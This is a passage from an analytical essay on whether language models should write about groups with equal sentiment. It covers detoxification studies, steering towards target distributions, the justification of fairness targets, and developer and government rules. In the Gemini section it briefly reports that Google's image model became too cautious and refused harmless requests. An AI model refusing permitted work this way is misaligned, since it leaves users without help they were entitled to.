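Sentiment training could go wrong in the same way if group words also affect its classifier's scores. Xu and colleagues predict that controlling sentiment will affect which races a model writes about, because sentiment datasets are often biased too, but they did not test this. Detoxification pushes all text towards a low toxicity score and does not compare groups, so a model can easily succeed by avoiding a group that the classifier tends to score as toxic. A model trained for equal sentiment could instead compensate for a biased classifier by writing more positively about the group. The occupations disappeared from Huang's texts for yet another reason. The penalty rewarded the model for treating different occupations as the same. The detoxification studies are therefore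 good evidence that a classifier's mistakes end up in a model's text, but weak evidence about what equal sentiment would do to text about minorities.

### Google's image generator

The best-known case of overcorrection involves images. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reported a surge of complaints about the race of historical figures in the pictures. Gizmodo (2024) mentions pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and an apparent refusal to show white people.

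Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation of what went wrong. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

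The case shows that a reasonable default for one kind of prompt can produce falsehoods when a developer applies it to another. It supports the context-conditional target, because Raghavan distinguishes an open request for someone walking a dog from a request set in a particular historical context. But it doesn't test equal sentiment, because Google was adjusting who appeared in pictures, and a picture of a Black Viking need not be more or less positive than one of a white Viking. A closer parallel in text would be a model that described every country's history with the same sentiment.

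### The method or the goal

Supporters of parity can reply that these failures come from crude methods. A model could write about cakes for bakers and audits for accountants, and use a positive tone equally often for both. Welbl and colleagues also thought the trade-off they found might be avoidable with less biased classifiers.

This defence works only for some prompts. Suppose every accurate account of one country's recent history scores between 0.1 and 0.4, and every accurate account of another's scores between 0.6 and 0.9. Each text about the first country would have to move by at least 0.2 to reach the second country's range, so no improvement in training can bring the distance between the two distributions below 0.2 while keeping all the texts accurate. By contrast, the prompt "My friend is a baker, and we" fits almost any tone, so the distance can fall to zero without making any text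 inaccurate, and any distortion comes from the method.

A better method could also learn when to ignore the group. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a system that removes details about users' identity from their questions only where they are irrelevant. Its rewritten questions agreed with human judgements in 98.8% of cases. The paper is about how well a model serves its users, where relevance is often clear. For example, a user's age may affect the answer to a medical question but not the answer to a sum. Relevance is often harder to judge in text about groups, such as the short introduction to a country discussed earlier.

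### Steering towards a stated distribution

Newer methods let a developer choose a distribution and train the model to produce it. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, did this for sentiment as well as gender and race. For sentiment, they aimed for a third of the texts about each occupation to be positive, a third neutral and a third negative.

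Their method separates the choice of tone from the writing. They gave the model a special token for each tone, and trained it to produce these tokens in the chosen proportions by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_i p^{*}_i \log \frac{p^{*}_i}{p_i}$$

where $p^{*}_i$ is the target share for tone *i* and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to its token. A second penalty taught the model to write text that matches the token. To answer a prompt, the model draws a token at random and then writes accordingly. Unlike embedding regularisation, nothing in this procedure asks the model to treat a nurse and a mechanic as the same.

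The researchers tested four models on short answers about a worker's mood and on stories about a worker. Another language model judged the tone of the stories. They measured the error as the average difference between each tone's share and one third. For three tones, multiplying the error by 1.5 gives the share of texts that would have to change tone to reach the target.

| Model | Short answers, before | Short answers, after | Stories, before | Stories, after |
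|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.405 | 0.114 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.287 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.159 | 0.199 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.269 | 0.182 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The method brought stories closer to the target in every model, although 48% of the larger Qwen model's stories would still have needed a different tone. It made Llama 3.1 8B's short answers worse. Stating the target in the prompt did not help with short answers. With the target in the prompt, the larger Qwen model gave every short answer the same tone, probably because it wrote each one separately, without access to the others. The method hardly changed the balance of men and women in stories, so tone seems easier to control than gender.

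These errors measure distance from the target, not the gap between occupations. Before training, about 94% of the larger Qwen model's short answers about a typical occupation had the same tone. If that tone was the same across occupations, the model was already close to parity, and training changed the distribution they shared rather than closing a gap.

The tests also don't show whether enforcing equal sentiment made the text worse. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues found little change in general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness, but this result is for models trained on gender statistics, not models trained for sentiment. They did not measure whether a story about a nurse was still recognisably about nursing. Their typical story prompt for sentiment also asked for "a specific emotional tone", so a gloomy story is less surprising than it would be after an open prompt.

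Related work has made this kind of control more general. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) addresses a problem with reinforcement learning methods that compare several answers to the same prompt and reward those above the average. If the reward depends on how well the whole set matches the target distribution, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. The paper's method instead credits each answer according to whether the model produces its outcome too rarely or too often. Models trained this way came much closer to distributions they had not seen in training and largely kept their general abilities. The method needs a finite set of outcomes, which a developer could get for tone by sorting texts into classes.

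None of this favours parity over other targets. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, used closely related training methods to move the link between gender and profession towards either a 50–50 split or US labour statistics. In three older models, they almost eliminated the deviation from an equal split and cut the deviation from the labour statistics by 30 to 75%. A developer could use the same tools to match sentiment to a real-world record, but there is no record of the right sentiment.

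### Trading equality against other qualities

Changing a model's overall tone is easier than changing the gaps in sentiment between groups. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) reports that giving a model a personality in the prompt often made its text about all groups more positive but left those gaps mostly unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, a disagreeable personality widened the gender gap. Prompts that instead tell a model to be unbiased can make it deny real differences between groups.

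Training can also affect groups or attributes that nobody meant to change. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tried four methods on ten models and found that reducing stereotypes about one attribute, such as gender, often affected stereotypes about others, such as religion. Such effects are not always harmful, since Lan and colleagues saw improvements in categories they had not trained on. But a developer who equalises sentiment for occupations would need to retest nationalities and religions.

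*Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (Islam, 2026) treats these trade-offs as the main problem. The models in this study wrote messages about climate change and vaccination for men and women of different ages. Either the same model or a larger one then revised the messages to reduce differences between groups. Stricter versions of the method rejected revisions that suited their audience much less well or made another difference much larger. From the rest, they picked revisions on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other candidate was better on one measure without being worse on another. The original model then learned from the chosen messages.

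One of the measures was how many emotions, such as fear or optimism, appeared at significantly different levels for different groups. Another, from 0 to 1, was how well a message suited its audience. Some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

| Topic | Training | Emotions differing by gender | Emotions differing by age | Fit to audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | None | 11 | 20 | 0.954 |
| Climate | The model's own revisions of paired messages, judged on several measures | 1 | 22 | 0.945 |
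| Vaccination | None | 1 | 24 | 0.959 |
| Vaccination | A larger model's revisions, one message at a time | 0 | 15 | 0.913 |
| Vaccination | The model's own revisions of paired messages, judged mainly on persuasive style | 1 | 19 | 0.963 |

The climate messages for men and women became much more alike with little loss of fit. For vaccination, the method that removed the most emotional differences also produced the worst fit. The model's own revisions of paired messages removed fewer differences but slightly improved the fit, so making messages more equal doesn't always make them less relevant. However, that method widened the gender gap in formality. No method was best on every measure, and the gains didn't reliably carry over to another model. When Islam trained Gemma 2 9B on a larger model's revisions of paired vaccination messages, the number of emotions that differed by gender rose from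 2 to 6.

This is encouraging for the defence of parity, but the messages were written for the groups, not about them, and counting significant differences ignores their size. For text about groups, the 2019 experiment is the only one of these studies to measure both the sentiment gap and relevance to the prompt, and it found a trade-off between the two. The 2026 work shows that developers can at least partly steer the tone of stories towards a chosen mix. To test whether they can close gaps without distortion, researchers would need to measure the gaps, relevance and factual accuracy of the same texts, and treat open prompts about friends and musicians separately from prompts about a country's history.

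## How a target can be justified, and who may set it

Developers can train a model towards stories that are one third positive, one third neutral and one third negative, but the training method doesn't justify that split. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) finds that in much recent work, researchers choose a target distribution and measure or train a model against it, generally without explaining why it should be the standard. The paper sets out what such an explanation would have to cover. It is about which people a model invents when a prompt leaves demographic details open. The dispute over sentiment is about how a model portrays a group that the prompt names, which the paper excludes, but most of its questions apply there too.

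### Chief executives

Zheng and colleagues asked each of six models 30 times to create a character who is a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. An evaluator could set the target at 33.0%, which is women's share of actual US chief executives, at 49.8%, their share of the resident population, or at 50.0%, an equal split between women and men. They could also hold that no percentage is right.

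These models generated too many women by all three figures, so the choice of figure affects only the size of the excess. The choice would matter more for a model that generated 40% women, which is too many compared with actual executives but too few by the other two figures. The population share and the equal share are nearly the same for gender but can be far apart for religion or ethnicity.

### Four decisions before there is a target

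Someone who wants to turn a comparator into a target has to make four decisions, which Zheng and colleagues call commitments.

| Decision | Their answer for invented characters | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| What the outputs distribute, and for what use | The chance of appearing in a role, in ordinary contemporary writing | There is nothing definite to assess |
| Whose representation counts | People who live in the place named | A dataset becomes the standard without a reason |
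| How to divide the weight | Equally among those people | There are no shares |
| How to measure the result | With census and survey figures | There is no score |

An invented chief executive has no true gender, so no single output can get it wrong. Any unfairness lies in a pattern across many outputs, in which some kinds of people keep getting a role and others never do. Zheng and colleagues assume the user wants an ordinary present-day character, not a historical reconstruction or a simulation of the workforce.

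Most of the argument is about whose representation counts. Zheng and colleagues don't doubt the accuracy of the 33.0% figure, but they reject it as a target for fiction. The figure results from schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and it doesn't help decide which of these influences should carry over into fiction. A story can also depict a chief executive's work accurately even if the character doesn't match the people who now hold the job. Someone simulating the workforce has a reason to reproduce the 33.0%, but would have to state that aim.

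Zheng and colleagues instead accept the resident population as the target, on the grounds that "in the United States" names a society and that it matters whether its members appear. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the phrase might only describe the setting. They concede that the wording does not require their reading, which they adopt as a premise, and that borders, migration and census practice have their own histories. They reply that living in a country makes someone part of the society in the prompt, whereas figures on who holds a job record who got it. Rejecting that reply leaves a critic without a target, but it gives no reason to prefer the 33.0%.

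Counting residents does not yet give any shares. For that, Zheng and colleagues presume that people get equal weight unless someone defends a relevant difference between them. If $C_a$ is the set of residents in category *a* and $\mathcal{P}$ the whole population, the target share is

$$P^{*}(a) = \frac{|C_a|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

This share is the same for every role, so half of the nurses and half of the cleaners should be women too. Giving every category an equal share is a different rule. Suppose 90% of a country follows one religion and 10% another. Equal category shares give each believer in the smaller religion nine times the weight of a believer in the larger one. If a census then splits the smaller religion into two denominations, its followers' share of the characters rises from half to two thirds, although they are still 10% of the population. Giving each person equal weight would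 keep their share at 10%.

Other rules could guarantee that small groups appear at least sometimes, or give some groups extra weight to correct past neglect. Zheng and colleagues count these as only intentions until someone states which groups they cover, how large the adjustment is and how the remaining share is divided. Diversity measures also imply a target. A developer who maximises entropy, a common measure of how evenly outputs are spread, has chosen equal category shares without saying so.

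### Rescoring the same texts

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, to find out how much the choice of comparator matters. Six models wrote stories and character sketches about a doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive or cleaner in 12 places. With two kinds of prompt and 30 outputs for each combination, this came to 51,840 texts. They compared the characters with the population using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

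$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

which, with logarithms to base 2, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common. If every character belonged to a religion that a fifth of the population follows, the divergence would be 0.61.

They then replaced each population target with an equal share for each category and rescored the same texts. The averages below cover race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A cell is one combination of place, role, format and attribute.

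| Model | Divergence from population | Divergence from equal shares | Fall in the average | Average change per cell, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.046 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.068 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.069 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.068 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.041 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.333 |

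A model that matched the population exactly would score at most about 0.03 by chance, so all six models were far from matching it. Swapping the comparator moved individual cells by about 0.3, but some rose while others fell, so each model's average dropped by only 0.04 to 0.07. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max also changed places at the bottom of the ranking. The comparator decides the result for many roles and countries, which the averages alone don't show.

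These figures describe what models write when told to state a character's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Without that instruction, the texts gave enough information only about gender. Suitable population data on ethnicity existed for just five of the 12 places. The language of the prompt also mattered in a pilot with one DeepSeek model, where 68% of the characters were women when the prompts were in English and 43% when they were in Chinese.

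### From a score to a verdict

Zheng and colleagues do not call any of these models unfair. Calling them unfair would require two more premises. One is that unfairness in who appears is the same thing as distance from the best-justified target. Someone who cares only that every group appears sometimes, or that a model doesn't keep using one default character, would reject this premise. It also ignores how the characters are portrayed, so a model could match the population and still stereotype everyone.

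The other premise is that the measured score is close to the one that matters. Let *d* be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which behaves like an ordinary distance. Then

$$|d(\hat q, \hat P) - d(q, P^{\dagger})| \le d(\hat q, q) + d(\hat P, P^{*}) + d(P^{*}, P^{\dagger})$$

Here $\hat q$ is the mix of characters in the sample and $q$ is the mix the model would produce in the long run. $\hat P$ is the target from census data, $P^{*}$ is the target that perfect data would give, and $P^{\dagger}$ is the target that would withstand every objection. Sampling more outputs shrinks the first term on the right, better data shrink the second, and only argument can shrink the third. Nobody knows how large the third term is. If several targets remain defensible, Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores across them.

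### The same questions about tone

Zheng and colleagues do not apply their framework to sentiment, so the extension here is not theirs. Its main difficulty comes at the third decision. Giving every resident equal weight determines each group's share, because a census counts Muslims and Christians, but no census measures how positive a text about a Muslim should be. Equal weight therefore supports at most the conclusion that tone should not depend on the group. It does not determine which sentiment distribution the groups should share.

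A developer who wants a definite distribution has to take it from some record of how people write or feel about the group, and such records are the ones that most need a defence. Zheng and colleagues distinguish them from records of who belongs to the group. A census and a country's films may cover the same population, but the films record a history of representation, and a developer who adopts them as the target commits the model to repeating that history. Supporters of record-matching use training text, encyclopedias and opinion surveys, which all record how others portray or regard a group. They also use documented facts, which don't record this but have no tone from which to take a distribution.

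Holding the context fixed doesn't supply the missing reason either. Zheng and colleagues discuss a theory of fairness under which people with equal claims should face the same distribution of benefits and harms, whatever their group. The context-conditional target has the same form, with context in place of claims. The theory leaves open by design what gives someone a claim, because that depends on the system's purpose.

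### Three texts about Syrians

A language model is for many things, so the target may differ from one use to the next.

| | Encyclopedic answer about Syria | Story about a Syrian shopkeeper | Letter turning down an applicant with a Syrian name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To inform a reader | To tell a story about an invented person | To tell a real person about a decision |
| Who has a stake | Syrians, and readers who want the truth | Syrians in general, since the shopkeeper doesn't exist | The applicant |
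| What may change the tone | Documented events | What the user asks for | The decision and the application |

In an encyclopedic answer the facts come first, which supports a form of record-matching, but the facts don't fix the overall tone. Suppose sentences about the civil war score 0.2 for sentiment and sentences about geography, food and history score 0.6. A ten-sentence answer with two sentences on the war averages 0.52, one with four averages 0.44, and one with six averages 0.36. All three can be accurate, so the choice between them is editorial and depends on whether the reader is planning a school lesson or trying to understand the refugee crisis.

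The facts also change. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, an honest answer about Syria had to include an event that many Syrians celebrated and others feared. A fixed sentiment target would have been out of date within days. A developer can require consistency instead. If the model gives four sentences in ten to Syria's war, it should give about as much space to a war of similar scale and date elsewhere, and it should not describe the dead of one war more coldly than those of the other. This is the context-conditional target, which limits the difference in sentiment between comparable cases but doesn't set how positive or negative the answers should be.

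**The story.** The shopkeeper is invented, so no single story is wrong, just as no single chief executive was. If the user has mentioned only a nationality and a trade, neither justifies a sadder plot than a Danish shopkeeper would get. This use best supports equal sentiment distributions. The stories could still be very different, since a shop in Damascus and a shop in Aarhus sell different things to different customers.

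Equality of tone is not enough, though. A model could match the Danish stories on sentiment while giving every Syrian shopkeeper a lost home and a heart-warming rescue. Someone would also have to check how often the war appears. Mentioning it in every story would reduce Syrians to that one experience, while never mentioning it would leave out something that shaped many Syrian lives. Neither the population figures nor the argument for equality determines a percentage between these extremes. One could count how often Syrian authors mention the war, but that is also a record of portrayal, and many of them write about it because publishers abroad ask for it or because they lived through it. The prompt doesn't settle how happy stories about shopkeepers should be in general either, since that depends on the genre and what the user likes.

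A real person will read the letter, and the employer has already decided. Two applicants with the same application and the same result should get equally warm letters, whatever their names. The target is equal warmth with the context held fixed, and the context is unusually clear because the name has no bearing on anything the letter has to explain.

So here the reasoning does produce a specific target, a gap of zero, and a developer can reach it without measuring sentiment. The model can write the letter with a blank for the name, which the employer's software fills in afterwards, so the distribution of letters is the same for every name. This would not work for the story, where the shopkeeper's nationality is part of what the user asked for. Even for the letter, the argument doesn't determine how positive the letters should be. A warm refusal may soften the news or raise false hopes, and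 professional custom differs between countries. Equally insulting letters would also have a gap of zero, so preventing them takes a separate rule.

Developers face a difficulty because one model writes all three texts, often with no indication of what they are for. "Write something about Syria" could be a request for either of the first two. Zheng and colleagues warn that whoever runs an evaluation can also change the declared use to suit the result. For example, a company could excuse gloomy stories about shopkeepers by calling its product a reference work. They recommend publishing the declared use so that others can contest it, which raises the question of who gets to declare it.

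### What developers have written down

Huang and colleagues looked to law or regulators for a definition of fairness, but developers have written most of the rules that apply to how models portray groups.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, has a section on fairness that neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override. A model should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details, and when it helps with decisions it should not favour anyone because of demographic traits unless law or context requires this. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student called Mike, then the same proof by Maria, and the model must give both the same score.

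The section adds that a model should not avoid discussing group differences. If a user asks for American SAT scores by ethnicity, the model should give the figures, and the section's example answer also mentions that unequal income and schooling influence them. Gardiner similarly recommends presenting crime statistics together with their explanation.

These rules determine how a model should handle the letter and help with the encyclopedic answer, but they give little guidance on the story. The ban on preferences covers help with decisions, and writing a story doesn't involve helping anyone decide. The dispute is over whether a Syrian nationality is a "relevant" detail for the mood of a plot. OpenAI did not set a sentiment distribution or a rate at which any theme should appear.

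OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attention to the circumstances of people an answer affects, and respect for relevant social and professional norms. This fits the idea that a refusal letter and a short story should meet different standards. It also leaves more to the model's judgement, and an auditor cannot easily test for care.

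Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side, and that most of the rules are defaults that users and businesses can change. If a thousand users ask for tragedies set in Aleppo, the model's texts about Syrians will be sad, and OpenAI's approach would not require it to refuse. A target for tone could therefore sensibly cover only the tone that a model adds on its own.

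Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The older example of Mike and Maria has the same limitation, because identical proofs deserve identical scores on almost any theory of fairness. An example about two wars or two shopkeepers would have revealed much more about what OpenAI wants.

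Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic lists equal and fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among many values for Claude to weigh. Anthropic also asks for balance, accuracy and neutral wording on contested political topics, and it warns against flattening the world's diversity. A model that followed this warning would try not to write about every nationality in the same bland voice. But the constitution does not rank these values for a text about a group or specify a sentiment distribution.

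This restraint is reasonable because a fixed distribution would be wrong for at least one of the three texts about Syrians. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that if the company trained its models on its own view of the social good, it would be exercising very broad authority over moral questions. This is a fair concern, but if a company sets no target, its model will still have some default tone towards Syrians, which comes from the training data and the raters who scored the model's answers.

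In its 2025 document, OpenAI also relies on competition. It gives businesses wide latitude because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose customers. Competition may protect users in this way, but it does little for people a model writes about, such as a Syrian shopkeeper who has never used a chatbot and so can't switch to a rival that portrays Syrians better.

### What governments have required

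Elected governments have a better claim to decide on behalf of people who are not customers. The most relevant American rule is a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

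The practices the order opposes include manipulating racial or sexual representation in outputs, and it cites as an example a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Its principle of truth-seeking supports the encyclopedic answer about Syria, but its effect on stories is less clear. An official might regard training for equal sentiment as manipulation. A developer could reply that the training only removes an unjustified preference, or could publish the target so that users can see it. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the order's principles into contracts and request documentation from vendors. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a distribution of sentiment.

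European law concentrates on discrimination. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applications, to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. A directive from 2000 bans discrimination by ethnic origin in employment. It could apply to an applicant whose name marks him as an Arab, and a much colder letter might become evidence in his case. The directive exempts differences of treatment based on nationality, so the word "Syrian" in the letter covers both ethnic origin, which the directive protects, and nationality, which it does not.

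For stories and encyclopedias, EU law mostly sets only a minimum standard. A 2008 framework decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to hatred or violence against groups defined by race, religion or national or ethnic origin. Like the developers' rules, these EU laws fit the context-conditional target when a decision is at stake, and in other cases they fit the goal of preventing harm.

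It is probably good that governments have gone no further. A law that set how warmly models write about countries would let a government decide how favourably they describe it and its enemies. The People's Daily illustrates the risk, since its portrayal of poor people changed with Communist Party policy. Democratic governments also answer to their own voters, and few Syrians, for example, are among them. These governments have more authority over letters to people within their borders than over the portrayal of people elsewhere.

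### Asking the public

A third possibility is to ask people directly. Constantin reports that OpenAI invites the public to say where they disagree with the balance in its new Model Spec. In an earlier experiment that went further, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that this model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

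This is encouraging evidence that members of the public can write usable rules. But these were general rules, such as asking for balanced and objective answers, which do not settle the four decisions about a target. People who agree that a model should be impartial can still disagree about whether equal sentiment is impartial.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to respect disagreement. In Overton pluralism, one answer presents the range of reasonable views. In steerable pluralism, the model adopts a particular perspective on request. In distributional pluralism, the model's answers over many runs match the spread of views in a population.

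Each suits some texts better than others. An encyclopedic answer about the fall of Assad calls for a range of views, since it should probably report how different Syrians see it. The story calls for steering, since the user can choose whose point of view to see the shop from. None of them suits the letter. Distributional pluralism is a good aim for a model that simulates a survey, but a poor one for a model that speaks to the people in it. If a tenth of the public dislikes Syrians, a model that matched public opinion would write a tenth of its letters to them coldly.

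Models fall short of pluralism even where it is the right aim. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that post-training makes a model's answers match the spread of human opinion less closely. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), researchers asked Americans whether models' answers to disputed questions represented their own views. Eight models averaged about 0.35 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that people with each distinct viewpoint felt represented.

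### Members of a group and everyone else

When the public is consulted on how to portray a minority, the minority's own views can be outvoted. Suppose 2% of the people consulted belong to a group, and 70% of them find a certain kind of praise demeaning, while only 20% of everyone else does. Only 21% object overall, so a majority vote would approve the praise even though most of the people it describes reject it.

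People from different groups can judge the same text differently. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal et al., 2022), African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters from neither group judged the same online comments. When comments mentioned those identities, the raters' own identity had a statistically significant effect on what they called toxic. In *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (Gadiraju et al., 2023), 56 people with disabilities discussed text from a language model in focus groups. They seldom called it plainly offensive, but they objected to subtler patterns, such as portraying disabled people as sad and passive or as existing to inspire others. An inspiring story would score high on sentiment, and a panel of people without disabilities might well have liked it.

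This is a reason to give a group's own members more weight than their numbers alone would give them when the issue is whether a text demeans them, since they bear the harm and often recognise a stereotype that others miss. This reason is much weaker when the issue is what happened in the past. Members of a group that committed a massacre may find an accurate account of it insulting, but a model should still give that account.

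Members of a group may also disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues list several groups that an evaluator might mean by a country's people, including its residents, its citizens and the readers of a text. These groups differ greatly for Syria because millions of Syrians live abroad as refugees. A shopkeeper who stayed in Damascus and one who now runs a shop in Berlin may both dislike how models write about Syrians. One may object that every story mentions the war, and the other that the stories never mention the reasons for it. A developer who consulted only one of them would miss the other's complaint. If the developer consulted both, it would be better to publish both answers, and a model's score under each, than to average them.
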